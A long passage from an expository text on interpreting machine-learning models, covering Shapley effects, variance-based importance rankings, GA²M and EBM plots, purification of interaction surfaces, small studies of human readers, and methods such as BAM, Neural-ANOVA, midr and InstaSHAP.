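The Shapley effect also works for dependent attributes, provided we measure what a group of attributes explains by the best possible prediction from that group. It is never negative, it exists even when some combinations of values never occur, and it always gives two identical columns the same credit. In the example x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ scored −7 percent, the Shapley effect of x₁ is +7 percent.

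A Shapley effect can credit an attribute that doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose the model's prediction is x₁, and x₂ is a normal attribute with a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Attribute x₂ explains 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance if it is added first and none if it is added after x₁. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 32 percent.

Owen and Prieur accept this result, whereas Potts and Weidensager consider it an improvement when such attributes lose their importance. They are answering different questions. Someone checking whether a lending model uses ethnicity needs a score that is zero when it doesn't. A figure like the 32 percent is relevant to how much of the prediction ethnicity could reveal through postcode and income.

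For independent attributes, the Shapley effect is at least as large as the own index and no larger than the total index. Lamboni (2026) points out in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that this ordering fails when attributes are dependent. If two identical columns determine the output, each explains 100 percent of the variance alone and adds 0 percent to the other, so each has an own index of 100, a Shapley effect of 50 and a total index of 0. An analyst who deleted every attribute with a total index of zero would delete both columns and lose all the variance they explain.

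### A ranking of the model's attributes

Sensitivity indices describe the function the algorithm learned, which may differ from the process that produced the data if the model fits poorly. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ + 0.1x₄, with four independent attributes of mean 0 and variance 1. A pair model can learn only the last term, so x₄ gets an index of 100 percent, although the other three attributes account for 99 percent of the target's variance.

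Overfitting causes the opposite problem. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 attributes unrelated to the target. Average Shapley values, which are based on the model's predictions, correctly showed that the trees relied on these attributes. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error on test rows rises after shuffling a column, also correctly showed that none of them helped predict new cases.

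A simple precaution is to publish, next to the ranking, the share of test variance that the model explains. In the example with x₄, the model explains 1 percent, so even 100 percent of the explained variance is very little. This share doesn't show which attributes are missing from the ranking, but if a black box predicts much better on the same rows, the analyst has good reason to suspect that some are missing.

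### Equally good models, different rankings

High accuracy doesn't determine the ranking either. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, the attributes have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and noise accounts for half of the target's variance. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.44 and 0.56 raises the mean squared error by only 1 percent, and a data set of ordinary size may be too small to distinguish the two models. By squared weights, x₁ gets 50 percent of the credit in the first model, 87 percent in the second, and 13 percent if the second model's weights are swapped. Counting the covariance narrows the range to between 27 and 73 percent, but either attribute can still rank first.

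Breiman suggested averaging many good models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) replies that this may leave the same problem, since many different averages may also fit the data well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) instead reports a range for each attribute in a GAM, from the lowest to the highest importance it has in any model close to the best. An attribute with a high minimum matters in every good model, and one with a low maximum matters in none. In the example above, both attributes would have wide ranges, correctly showing that the data don't determine which matters more.

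The range of importance scores across good models also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing scores for sets of good models were unstable when the data changed slightly, and proposed reporting a distribution of importance values instead. All these methods also assume that some of the good models reflect how the data arose, which *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes as a hope. If every model in the set allows interactions between at most two attributes, but the target depends on an interaction among three, a narrow range would be falsely reassuring.

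### Prediction and cause

An attribute can be important for prediction without causing the target. For example, admission to intensive care would probably rank high in a model of pneumonia deaths because doctors send the sickest patients there, even though keeping those patients out of intensive care would not save them.

A cause can also rank last. If smoking affects a disease only by damaging the lungs, and the table contains an exact measure of that damage, the best model doesn't depend on smoking. Smoking's total index is then zero, even though preventing people from smoking would prevent the disease. Better accuracy doesn't fix either problem, because both models are already correct about who is likely to fall ill or die. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires an experiment, or assumptions about which attributes affect which others.

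### Rare cases and different goals

Variance is an average over all the rows, so a large but rare effect gets a small sensitivity index. Suppose a drug allergy affects one patient in a thousand and adds 3 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by 20. The variance of this term is about 0.009. Another attribute divides the patients into two equal groups whose log-odds differ by 0.4, which is a factor of 1.5 in the odds. Its variance is 0.04, more than four times as large. A hospital that pruned its model by sensitivity index could therefore remove the allergy before the other attribute.

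EBM's usual importance score makes this worse. It is the average absolute size of an attribute's contribution, weighted by the number of rows in each bin. The common attribute scores 0.2 and the allergy 0.006, a ratio of about 33, because averaging absolute values gives less weight to extremes than averaging squares.

The ranking also depends on which output the analyst cares about. Owen gives indices for a simplified model of a river with a dyke:

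| Input | Water height | Overflow above the dyke | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Height of the dyke | 0 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The dyke has no effect on the water height in this model, but it matters a good deal for whether the river floods. The best remedy is to choose the output that matters before computing the ranking. For example, a hospital worried about rare disasters could rank the attributes by their effect on whether the predicted risk passes a danger level. Researchers have developed indices for such purposes, including the quantile-based indices in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021).

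### What a ranking adds to the plots

A sensitivity index has no sign. In the pneumonia model, an expert could flip the sign of the asthma term, so that asthma raised the predicted risk by as much as it had lowered it. This would make the model much safer, but the term's index would stay the same. A rising line, a falling line and a U-shaped curve can also all have the same index.

Reducing an interaction to a number loses even more information. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAILS* that most methods for explaining interactions in black boxes only detect them or measure their strength. In one of their examples, electricity use follows different daily patterns on weekdays and weekends. An index could show that time of day and type of day interact, but an energy company would need the two daily curves to plan its supply. The SAILS method recovers such shapes by fitting GAMs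 to small changes in the black box's predictions, though it has difficulty with strongly correlated attributes.

A GA²M already has the curves and surfaces, so its ranking is mainly useful for deciding which of the 820 possible plots to look at first. The index can also correct a misleading impression from a plot. The allergy term would have one of the most dramatic plots in the hospital's model, but its small index would show that it rarely affects a prediction. A reader needs both the plot and the index to decide whether to keep the term.

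Rankings are not special to low-order models. For any black box with independent attributes, Owen describes how to estimate the total index by sampling:

1. Draw two random cases and predict the target for the first.
2. Replace one attribute in the first case with its value from the second, and predict again.
3. Square the change in the prediction, average over many draws and divide by twice the variance of the predictions.

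With 40 attributes and 10,000 draws, this takes 410,000 predictions, which is little computation for most models. Measuring all 780 pairs in a similar way takes another 7.8 million predictions, and each result combines the pair's own interaction with every higher-order interaction that includes both attributes. Ferrere and colleagues fit Hooker's decomposition to a black box's predictions, using polynomials divided by the density of the data. In their experiments, terms of order one and two often captured most of the variance.

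An analyst can calculate a low-order model's indices without sampling or fitting a second model. The cosine model's weights give the indices of its terms exactly, under the distribution that the cosines assume. If the attributes are dependent, the analyst can purify the surfaces and calculate the terms' variances and covariances directly from the rows of the table. Shapley effects for independent attributes are just as easy to calculate, because each surface's index divides equally between its two attributes. For a general function of 40 attributes, the definition of Shapley effects involves about 1.1 trillion groups of attributes, so *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* proposes a sampling method to approximate the effects.

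An analyst can also act on a low score more selectively in a GA²M than in a random forest. In a GA²M, the score for a pair belongs to a surface that the analyst can delete, and the remaining curves and surfaces still make up a working model. A random forest has no such surface, so the analyst can remove a whole attribute and retrain the forest, but can't remove one interaction and leave the others unchanged.

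## Can people actually read a model made of curves and surfaces?

An analyst can delete a term from a GA²M without changing the others, but someone must first notice from the plot that the term is wrong. The best evidence that people can do this is the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. There are far fewer tests with readers, and their results are less encouraging.

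### The pneumonia model as the best case

The asthma effect was an artefact of treatment in intensive care. The model predicted fairly well who would die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that care.

Test data could not reveal this error, because the test patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out that learning such patterns even raises a model's test accuracy. He thinks the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

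The plots also revealed problems nobody had known about. The rules that researchers learned from the data in the 1990s included asthma's apparent protective effect on patients, but not the similar effects of chest pain and heart disease. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers recognised those two patterns only when they saw the additive model, although the old neural network had probably learned them too.

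Removing a bad term is simple. Caruana and colleagues shift every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. However, deletion may not remove the whole effect. The table also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, which presumably overlap with asthma, so their terms may contain part of the same benefit from intensive care.

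Asthma was also an easy case, because the plot contradicted something every doctor knows. The curve for age is harder to judge. Risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance at retirement. The second might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or from the fitting. They suspect the fall after 100 is mild overfitting. These guesses are sensible, but nobody can confirm them by looking at the curve.

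Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M with 3,956 attributes and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They sorted the terms for each of three patients by their contribution to that patient's risk, and did not try to examine the whole model. For one patient, the top six terms were all drugs, which together suggested a cancer that was not responding well to treatment.

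Those six contributions add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues write that the contributions triple the odds. If the model's developers can misjudge this scale, a busy doctor can too. Equal steps on the scale also change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 can raise a risk from 12 to 27 percent, or from 95 to 98 percent.

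### How curves and surfaces trade content

Even a reader who understands the scale can draw the wrong conclusion if the model divides an effect oddly between its terms. Suppose a model adds 1 to the risk score of patients who have both condition A and condition B, and adds nothing for anyone else. The table shows three ways to write this model as the sum of a constant, a term for A, a term for B and a surface for the pair.

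| Patient has | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| A only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| B only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Both | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

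Versions 1 and 2 make identical predictions, but their plots suggest different effects. Someone reading the plots of version 1 would conclude that neither condition matters by itself. In version 2, each condition seems to add a full point of risk, and the surface subtracts a point from anyone who has at least one.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, proposed a standard way to choose between such versions. Their procedure, purification, moves everything that a single attribute can express out of the surface and into that attribute's curve:

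1. For each value of A, average the surface over B. Subtract the averages from the surface and add them to the curve for A.
2. Do the same for each value of B, averaging over A.
3. Repeat until every row and column of the surface averages zero. Then move the average of each curve into the constant.

The table below shows how the surface of version 1 changes if all four kinds of patient are equally common. Each cell shows its values at the start, after step 1 and after step 2.

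| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0 → 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 → −0.25 |
| A present | 0 → −0.5 → −0.25 | 1 → 0.5 → 0.25 |

The result is version 3, the functional ANOVA of the model. Starting from version 2 gives the same result. One round is enough when the cells are equally common, and Lengerich and colleagues prove that the procedure still converges quickly when they are not.

The purified plots depend on which patients are in the table. Suppose only one patient in ten has A, half have B, and the two conditions are independent. The purified curve for B then rises by 0.1 instead of 0.5, because B now matters to fewer people. A hospital with a different mix of patients would get a different plot from the same model.

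Purification makes a visible difference on real data. Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees of depth two, which make at most two cuts per prediction, to California house prices. The raw surface for longitude and latitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected this. Purification moves less in a GA²M, which fits its curves first and then fits its surfaces to what the curves leave unexplained. In a GA²M of deaths in intensive care, the curve for age hardly changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many of the pairs, changed significantly. Purified curves can also be rougher than the originals, because the surfaces had masked some of the noise.

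Even after purification, the effect of one attribute is spread over several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from a GA²M of bicycle rentals, in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven surfaces. The change in predicted rentals between 8 and 10 in the morning on a working day depends on all eight plots. For most working days in the data, it is a fall of between 257 and 430 rentals.

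### One data set, several stories

Purification settles how to divide up a given function, but it can't help when quite different functions fit the data equally well. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) used nine algorithms to fit GAMs without pairwise interactions to ten classification data sets. The algorithms included EBM, splines, boosted one-cut trees and FLAM, which favours curves with long flat stretches. The average AUCs of these four families were between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another.

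The plots disagreed much more. One data set records whether 6,172 defendants in a Florida county reoffended. On this data, a greedy variant of EBM, which at each step improves the attribute that helps most, showed almost no effect of race (AUC 0.745), while splines showed a strong one (AUC 0.743). The splines also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while FLAM (AUC 0.742) showed it staying flat.

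Chang and colleagues' standard EBM, which cycled through all the attributes in turn, showed a much larger effect of race than their greedy variant. An auditor who saw only the greedy model might conclude that the data has no racial bias, but Chang and colleagues warn that the model could be picking up the effect of race through correlated attributes. EBM's current default spends most of its steps on the attribute with the largest estimated gain, so it may behave more like the greedy variant than the standard version they tested.

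Chang and colleagues also looked for known oddities in a table of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One attribute measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff usually skipped this measurement for healthier patients, and somebody had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. EBM and FLAM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The splines could not change that sharply, so they distorted the curve between 300 and 600.

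EBM also showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. This explanation is plausible, but their own simulation weakens it. They generated new outcomes from GAMs with known curves and refitted every method. When the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

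Chang and colleagues also used the simulations to score how well each method recovered the true curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. They took each method's lowest score over five kinds of true curve and averaged it over six data sets. No method did well on this measure, with FLAM getting 54, boosted one-cut trees 52, EBM 38 and splines 35. They conclude from all their tests that tree-based GAMs are the most trustworthy. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop EBM.

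Correlated attributes are a major cause of such disagreements and of unstable rankings. The 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues simulates an example with seven attributes. The target depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, but x₅ is nearly equal to the square of x₃. A neural additive model with the three correct attributes had an RMSE of 0.528, and replacing x₅ with x₃ raised it to 0.539. Noise alone would give an RMSE of 0.5. The second model shows a clear curve for x₃, although x₃ has no direct effect on the target.

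Some researchers have tried to fix this by penalizing correlation between the fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two attributes with a correlation of 0.9. Strengthening the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it remained hard to tell what each attribute contributed. Zhang and colleagues think it is better to show experts several good models than to present one as the answer. That is more honest, but it gives experts much more to read, since five versions of the pneumonia model would have 280 plots.

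### Tests with readers

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert et al., 2020) reported, five years after the pneumonia paper, that nobody had yet evaluated the interpretability of GA²Ms with human subjects. The team, based in Münster, trained a GA²M to predict deaths in intensive care. They showed four of its curves and four of its surfaces to twelve hospital doctors who had watched a ten-minute introduction.

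The doctors read values off the plots correctly 91 percent of the time. They also judged 30 yes-or-no statements each, such as whether risk was lowest at about 20 breaths per minute, and got 83 percent right. Guessing would give 50 percent, and knowing two thirds of the answers and guessing the rest would give about 83 percent. Their median confidence was "certain". They made no more errors with surfaces than with curves, which suggests that the surfaces in GA²Ms don't make them harder to read.

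The doctors then had to decide which terms to keep in the model, the step at which an asthma effect would be removed. Hegselmann and colleagues had chosen four terms that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors agreed with each other about as often as chance would produce, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the repaired model would have depended on which doctor repaired it. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They explain that some doctors kept doubtful terms and planned to treat the output with caution, while others kept only terms that matched their knowledge.

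The doctors complained most often about surfaces with weak signals and curves that fluctuated with small changes in the input. While preparing the test, the researchers also ran into a problem with the model having separate terms for a patient's total score on a coma scale and for the components of that score. Nobody could sensibly judge the plot of one of these terms without the others.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied the fluctuations directly. They recruited 83 people online and excluded 26 who missed at least one of five basic questions about line graphs. The remaining 57 then rated the mental effort of reading curves from 1 to 9. The 144 curves, shown without any labels, came from three kinds of GAM fitted to 20 real data sets.

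The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning points where a curve turns from rising to falling or back. It explained 86.4 percent of the variance in the average ratings, through the formula

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

A curve with 4 kinks therefore gets a predicted effort rating of 3.9, and one with 50 kinks gets 7.1. A staircase that only rises has no kinks, so EBM's steps add to the predicted effort only if they go up and down. In a preliminary analysis, more people also misread values from the curves with higher predicted effort.

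This gives developers an easy way to compare plots, but it measures only how hard a single unlabelled line feels to read. Kruschel and colleagues did not test surfaces, categories or several plots at once. Less effort also doesn't guarantee better understanding. A spline that smooths over the drop at 332 would probably be easier to read than EBM's curve, but readers would miss the drop, which is what they most needed to see.

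The most direct test of surfaces uses the bicycle example. It compares the GA²M with CALM, a model that replaces surfaces with several curves for the same attribute, each under a stated condition. For instance, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. CALM's developers asked 25 people how the prediction would change as the hour changed. The participants answered 54 percent of the questions correctly with CALM and 34 percent with the GA²M. Only 12 percent were right with the GA²M when asked how long the prediction would take to fall by a given amount. Expertise did not help, as the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning scored 31 percent with the GA²M.

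These results are worrying for anyone who relies on heat maps, but they come from the developers of the rival model, who chose questions about the kind of effect that CALM shows in a single plot. Everyone also saw the two models in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the scores. The percentages are consistent with only two questions per person for each model, which would mean 27 correct answers against 17.

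The evidence from people is therefore very limited. The three studies had 94 participants in total, only 12 of them doctors, and each study used a different task. No participant reviewed a complete model, and no study measured whether reading the plots led to better decisions.

### The price of simpler terms

The doctors' disagreement and the low scores on the bicycle questions suggest that a model isn't interpretable just because its terms can be plotted. This counts against the argument by Caruana and colleagues that a surface is readable because a heat map can display it. One response is to use fewer or simpler terms, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

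The pneumonia study includes an early measurement of this loss of accuracy. Medical experts had divided each numerical attribute into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. A GA²M that used these ranges instead of the original numbers lost about 0.01 in AUC, most of its 0.014 lead over logistic regression.

Hegselmann and colleagues lost more accuracy when they simplified their GA²M, and most of the loss came from removing attributes. With 714 attributes, the model had an AUC of 0.872. They cut the attributes to 34 to make a review feasible, and the AUC fell to about 0.851, close to the 0.848 of logistic regression with all 714. Reducing the surfaces from 561 to 34 then lowered the AUC by only another 0.002.

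CALM uses no surfaces. On 24 data sets, it added about eight curves to a GAM, while an EBM with pairs used about 15 surfaces. CALM was never clearly less accurate than the GAMs. Compared with the EBM with pairs, it was clearly more accurate on one data set, clearly less accurate on 11 and about equally accurate on 12.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, keeps the surfaces but makes them very simple. He argues that the surfaces in real GA²Ms are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. In his bivariate additive model, or BAM, every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two attributes:

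f = a × exp(−½(u₁² + u₂²)).

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley. The values u₁ and u₂ are distances from the centre along two perpendicular axes, each divided by a width. The axes can be tilted, and each has a different width on either side of the centre. Eight numbers therefore describe a whole surface. Training also chooses the two attributes for each hill.

Koike's model of survival on the Titanic is easy to follow because it has only three terms. The first is a hill that raises the predicted chances of women in first class, the second is a valley that lowers those of adults in the lower classes, and the third is a hill that raises those of women travelling without a husband or siblings. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to the log-odds. Adding the constant gives −1.92, or a 13 percent chance of survival.

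Koike used 15 hills for the main comparison. The table shows averages from five-fold cross-validation. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

| Data set | Linear model | EBM, curves only | BAM, 15 hills | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (RMSE) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| White wine quality (RMSE) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
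| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs. This is a little generous, since BAM did worse than the EBM without pairs on four of the six data sets, and the linear model was at least as good on diabetes. The Titanic scores varied by about 0.04 between folds, so BAM's lead there is not meaningful. BAM's real success was on the bicycle data, where its error was 34 percent lower than that of the EBM without pairs, although still 34 percent higher than that of the EBM with pairs.

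Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many plots the EBM has. For the 13 attributes of the bicycle data, an EBM with five pairs per attribute has 78 plots, so BAM's 15 simple hills leave much less to read. For the eight attributes of the Californian data, the EBM without pairs has only eight curves, and it outperformed BAM with 15 hills. Koike found that adding hills generally improved accuracy, so an analyst can choose how much more to read for a more accurate model.

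Simple shapes don't solve the other problems. Two of the three Titanic terms involve sex, so a reader still has to combine two maps to see what difference being a woman made. The result of training also depends on the random starting point. Koike trained each model ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error. He leaves to future work whether different sets of hills can fit equally well. He compared BAM's plots with EBM's by eye and didn't test whether other people understood BAM's better.

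## Can a more flexible model be made readable in the same way?

Koike simplified the surfaces and gave up some accuracy. An analyst can also train a model with no limit on interaction order and then split it into curves, surfaces and a remainder. MJBoost can be split this way because its units have a special form. Researchers have found ways to do something similar with ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles.

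### A network that integrates itself

The averages in a functional ANOVA are integrals. In *Neural-ANOVA*, Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024) note that approximating such an integral numerically with five attributes can take 10,000 or more predictions. Their method computes the integral exactly by evaluating the network 32 times.

It does this by fitting the network's *derivative* to the data. Suppose there are two attributes between 0 and 1. The training program differentiates the network N(x₁, x₂) once with respect to each attribute, and adjusts the weights until this mixed derivative matches the target. The derivative then makes the predictions, and N is its integral. The average prediction over the whole square is therefore

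N(1, 1) − N(1, 0) − N(0, 1) + N(0, 0).

We can check this on the product x₁x₂. A network that had learned it perfectly could be N = x₁²x₂²/4, whose mixed derivative is x₁x₂. At the four corners N equals 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, so the constant is 1/4. To average over x₂ alone, we differentiate N with respect to x₁ only and subtract the result at x₂ = 0 from the result at x₂ = 1. This gives x₁/2, as in the earlier calculation. With K attributes, a full average takes 2ᴷ evaluations.

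Limmer and colleagues first tried the method on a standard test function, sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1x₃⁴ sin(x₁), in which x₃ matters only through its interaction with x₁. The true sensitivity indices are 31.4 percent for x₁, 44.2 percent for x₂ and 24.4 percent for the interaction between x₁ and x₃. The network's estimates were 30.5, 43.9 and 25.6 percent.

They then compared prediction errors on this function, two engineering simulations and three real data sets. The "curves and pairs" column gives the error after deleting the network's higher-order terms. The errors are RMSEs on a rescaled target, in thousandths.

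| Task | Ordinary network | Neural-ANOVA, all orders | Neural-ANOVA, curves and pairs | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50.8 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 16.1 |
| Piston | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16.2 | 38.6 |
| Airfoil noise | 44 | 90 | 119 | 123 |
| Power plant output | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Concrete strength | 74 | 103 | 106 | 71 |

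Neural-ANOVA is accurate enough for almost any purpose on the simulated functions, but it is less convincing on the real data. Its error on airfoil noise is twice that of an ordinary network, so its exact account describes a much worse model. On concrete strength, a neural additive model with no interactions is clearly more accurate, which Limmer and colleagues blame on the dataset having too few rows for its eight attributes. They also left out a few runs on the airfoil and power plant data in which training diverged, which makes those two results look a little better than they should.

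The method doesn't scale well either. Training on the piston data, which have seven attributes, took 858 seconds instead of 121, and Limmer and colleagues describe the running time and numerical stability as satisfactory only up to about ten attributes. The ReLU, the most common kind of network unit, also works badly with it, because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and the mixed derivative of a flat piece is zero.

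The decomposition is the model itself, but a reader can't see all of it. With ten attributes, there are 55 curves and surfaces to plot, plus 968 terms of order three and above. An analyst can estimate the variance of those higher-order terms and report it as the remainder. For the piston, deleting the higher-order terms raises the error about a hundredfold, so someone who has studied all 28 plots still hasn't seen what makes the model so accurate. The integrals also treat every combination of values as equally likely, so when attributes depend on one another, the terms have the same weakness as MJBoost's.

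### Measuring how much the simple parts cover

Other methods can decompose an already trained model. *NObSP* (2026) projects a neural network's predictions to extract a curve for each input attribute, which leaves all the interactions together in the residual. An analyst who wants the surface for a pair of attributes has to compute another projection. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) similarly decomposes tree ensembles and allows for dependent attributes.

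Ferrere and colleagues applied their version of Hooker's decomposition to several kinds of model on six data sets, and measured the share of variance in each model's predictions that the simple parts could reproduce. The next table shows four of the data sets. For census income, they used only curves.

| Data set | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 92% | 91% | 96% |
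| California house prices | 86% | 88% (curves only) | 89% |
| Electrical grid stability | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| Census income (curves only) | 91% | 94% | 90% |

The decomposition failed to reproduce 14 percent of XGBoost's behaviour on the Californian data, but most of that shortfall could come from the polynomials it uses rather than from higher-order interactions. An EBM contains only curves and surfaces, so a perfect decomposition would reproduce all of it. The EBM column shows that this one reproduced 89 percent. The polynomials may be too smooth for the steps in both models. An analyst who reports a remainder should run the same method on a model known to have no higher-order interactions.

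Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, take a more direct approach. Their software fits a second model, made of curves and surfaces, to the predictions of the black box. It reports the share of the variance that the second model fails to reproduce:

U = Σ(ŷᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the black box's prediction for row i, sᵢ is the second model's, and ȳ is the average of the ŷᵢ.

They tested it on a small neural network trained on 2,000 rows of Friedman 1. With all ten curves and 45 surfaces, U was 0.0012 on the training rows and 0.0053 on new ones. The second model had overfitted the network's predictions, so only the figure for new rows fairly measures the remainder.

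Even at 0.0053, the second model is almost as far from the network it explains as the network is from the true function. The variance of Friedman 1 is about 23.8, so 0.0053 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.36 between the second model and the network. The network had an RMSE of 1.074 on targets whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, which implies that it differs from the true function by about 0.39.

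Fitting the second model to rows that occur in the data has a clear advantage over partial dependence plots. Asashiba and colleagues trained 50 networks on data in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. The networks' predictions were similar where there were data and differed elsewhere. The partial dependence plots varied between networks because they average over combinations that never occur, while the curves from midr stayed close to the true function in every trial.

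### Dividing up a single prediction

Many analysts explain a black box's predictions one at a time instead of describing the whole model. They use Shapley values, usually computed by a method called SHAP. The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the attributes of the case one by one, recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. An attribute's Shapley value is the change recorded for it, averaged over every possible order. The average prediction plus all the Shapley values equals the prediction for the case.

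This applies the rule behind Shapley effects to a prediction instead of the variance, and it again amounts to dividing each functional ANOVA term equally among its attributes.

The function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses as an example, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attributes are independent and average zero, and take a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1. The three terms are 2, −1 and −4, so the prediction is −3. Half of the interaction goes to each attribute:

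| | Own term | Half of the interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Changing x₁ from 2 to 0 would raise the prediction from −3 to −1, but in a chart of these values x₁ appears to have played no part. The attribute's own effect and its share of the interaction happen to cancel, and a reader could not discover this from the two Shapley values. There is also no remainder to show that an interaction is present, because the method divides interactions of every order fully among the attributes.

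### Training an additive model to give Shapley values

Like Shapley effects, exact Shapley values are slow to compute when there are many attributes. *InstaSHAP* trains an additive model that gives them almost at once. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a row and hide a random set of its attributes.
2. Use as the target the black box's expected prediction given the attributes that are still visible.
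3. Add up only the curves and surfaces whose attributes are all visible.
4. Adjust them to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the target.

The random sets usually hide either very few attributes or nearly all of them. With ten attributes, sets with one visible attribute come up 2.8 times as often as sets with five. When only x₁ is visible, its curve alone has to match the target, so it must contain everything x₁ can explain by itself. Training therefore purifies the surfaces as well. For a new case, the analyst evaluates the model once and splits each surface's contribution equally between its two attributes.

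The values are approximate if the black box contains higher-order interactions. The squared difference on new rows measures how much the additive model misses. On simulated data with ten attributes, the additive model learned the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, an earlier method that trains a network without the additive structure.

*InstaSHAP*'s more important result is a proof that Shapley values can answer every question about a function from a given class only if no function in the class has interactions. As a simple check, it recommends training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the black box, or can reproduce its predictions, the Shapley values are probably safe to use. Otherwise, they probably hide important interactions.

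In a test on bicycle rentals, a neural network left 6.6 percent of the variance unexplained, a GAM left 17.4 percent, and an additive model with a few interactions left 6.2 percent. In predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, the network was right 80.4 percent of the time, the GAM 72.4 percent and the additive model with interactions 82.2 percent. In both cases the Shapley values fail the check because the GAM was less accurate than the network, but the black box is also unnecessary because the additive model with interactions was slightly more accurate. The black box was worth using on photographs of 200 bird species, where it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for an additive model that could combine blocks of nine neighbouring image patches.

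The check can go wrong in both directions. A GAM may do badly because it was poorly trained, and it can do well even when the Shapley values are misleading, if the attributes are correlated. A GAM perfectly fits the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.5. But SHAP's original definition uses the same averages that split this sum into 1.5x₁, 1.5x₂ and a pair term of −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Dividing the pair term equally gives x₁ a Shapley value of 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, which depends on x₂ even though the function contains no interaction. *InstaSHAP* itself proves that with correlated attributes a GAM can represent functions that Shapley values can't describe properly, so passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it.

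### Curves that apply under a condition

CALM, the locally additive model whose developers tested readers on bicycle rentals, keeps one plot per attribute and draws several curves on it. Its prediction is

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

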